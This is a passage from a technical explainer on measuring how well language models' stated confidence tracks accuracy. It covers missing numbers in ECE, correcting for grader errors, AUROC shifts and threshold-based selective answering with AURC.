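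Tests can also remove information a model needs. Sharma and colleagues asked models to assign a priority to customer messages by a rule that depended on the customer's tier, then deleted the tier. Without it, two priority levels fitted equally well, so a calibrated model should have given each about 50%. Jev, a commercial model sold for its calibrated probabilities, still put 89% on one level on average.

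### Missing numbers, lost accuracy and grading errors

ECE normally leaves out responses without a readable number, and these are not a random sample. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found no usable number in 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the original Qwen3-14B gave a readable number in only 72% of responses to NQ-open.

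Counting a missing number as 0% can make a model look better. On NQ-open it lowered the original model's ECE from 0.436 to 0.410, because 0% is a good forecast for an answer that is probably wrong. It is fairer to compare models only on questions where all of them usually gave a number. Xi and colleagues also did this, and the average ECE over the four sets was 0.449 for the original model and 0.088 for the student trained on probe scores, so missing numbers don't explain the student's advantage.

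Calibration results should be reported alongside accuracy, since a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving empty answers with 0% confidence. The model should also be tested again after any later fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Confidence became a worse guide to output quality in 112 of them and a better one in 104. The study covers token probabilities and agreement between samples, so it is only indirect evidence about stated probabilities.

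Grading errors can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 95% for every answer, and the grader rejects one in twenty right answers. Measured accuracy is then about 90%, and ECE is about 0.05. Unlike chance error, this gap does not shrink with more questions.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct accuracy for such errors by using a sample of answers graded by people. If the grader accepts a share $s$ of right answers and rejects a share $t$ of wrong ones, a measured accuracy $\hat a$ corresponds to a true accuracy of

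$$a=\frac{\hat a+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

In the example, $s=0.95$ and $t=1$, so the formula corrects 90.25% back to 95%. To correct ECE the same way, a developer would have to apply the formula to each confidence group, and the grader's error rates might differ between groups.

Random grading errors also lower AUROC. For equal numbers of right and wrong answers, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives an expected shift of about $\epsilon\,|2A-1|$, where $A$ is the true AUROC and $\epsilon$ is the share of wrong grades. With 5% wrong grades, an AUROC of 0.85 becomes about 0.815. An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't change, so grading errors shrink the measured gap between good and bad methods.

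Human audits of graders find very different error rates. Xi and colleagues reviewed 214 of 500 graded trivia answers by hand and corrected one clear mistake and one borderline decision, which left ECE unchanged. Meyer and colleagues audited only the trivia answers marked wrong, which raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for one model and from 88% to 91.9% for the other. They therefore could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. A model grading claims from biographies marked 20 as contradicted by Wikipedia, and 15 of those labels were wrong.

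### What does a confidence threshold buy?

In selective answering, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question on. Even the original Qwen3-14B could gain a lot from this. Xi and colleagues sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions by the model's average stated probability. If the model answered all of them, about 29% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 5% if it answered only the 600 with the highest confidence. Passing on the other 400 would avoid about 256 wrong answers and give up 144 right ones.

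Using a confidence threshold to decide when a model should answer requires only good discrimination, as long as the developer has graded questions for choosing the threshold. Calibration matters when the threshold is instead calculated from the values of right and wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and not answering scores 0. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a positive expected score when $p-4(1-p)>0$, or when $p$ is above 80%.

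The original model's average stated probability is 80% or more in every tenth of the questions except the lowest. Answering the 900 questions in those nine tenths would give about 700 right and 200 wrong, for a total of −101 points. Answering only the top 600 would give +449. The student trained on probe scores states averages of 30 to 65% on the lowest 400 questions and at least 86% on the rest, so applying an 80% threshold to its stated probabilities would select roughly the right 600.

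A single threshold can favour one method by luck. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) avoids this by averaging the error rate over all thresholds, and lower values are better. AURC and ECE can rank methods differently. Meyer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower AURC when it judged its finished answer in a separate step (0.0071) than when it gave a number with the answer (0.0092), but the number given with the answer had the lower ECE. The model made only eight mistakes, so this difference is uncertain.

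AURC doesn't show whether a threshold based on the relative harm of each type of error will work, so the test should also add up the harm from the resulting decisions. Sharma and colleagues had Jev detect phishing emails, counting a missed attack as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. With that weighting, a system should flag any email with at least a 4.8% chance of being an attack. The answer Jev considered more probable was right for about 98% of the emails. But Jev was underconfident about legitimate emails and gave nearly all of them more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack, so the rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails.
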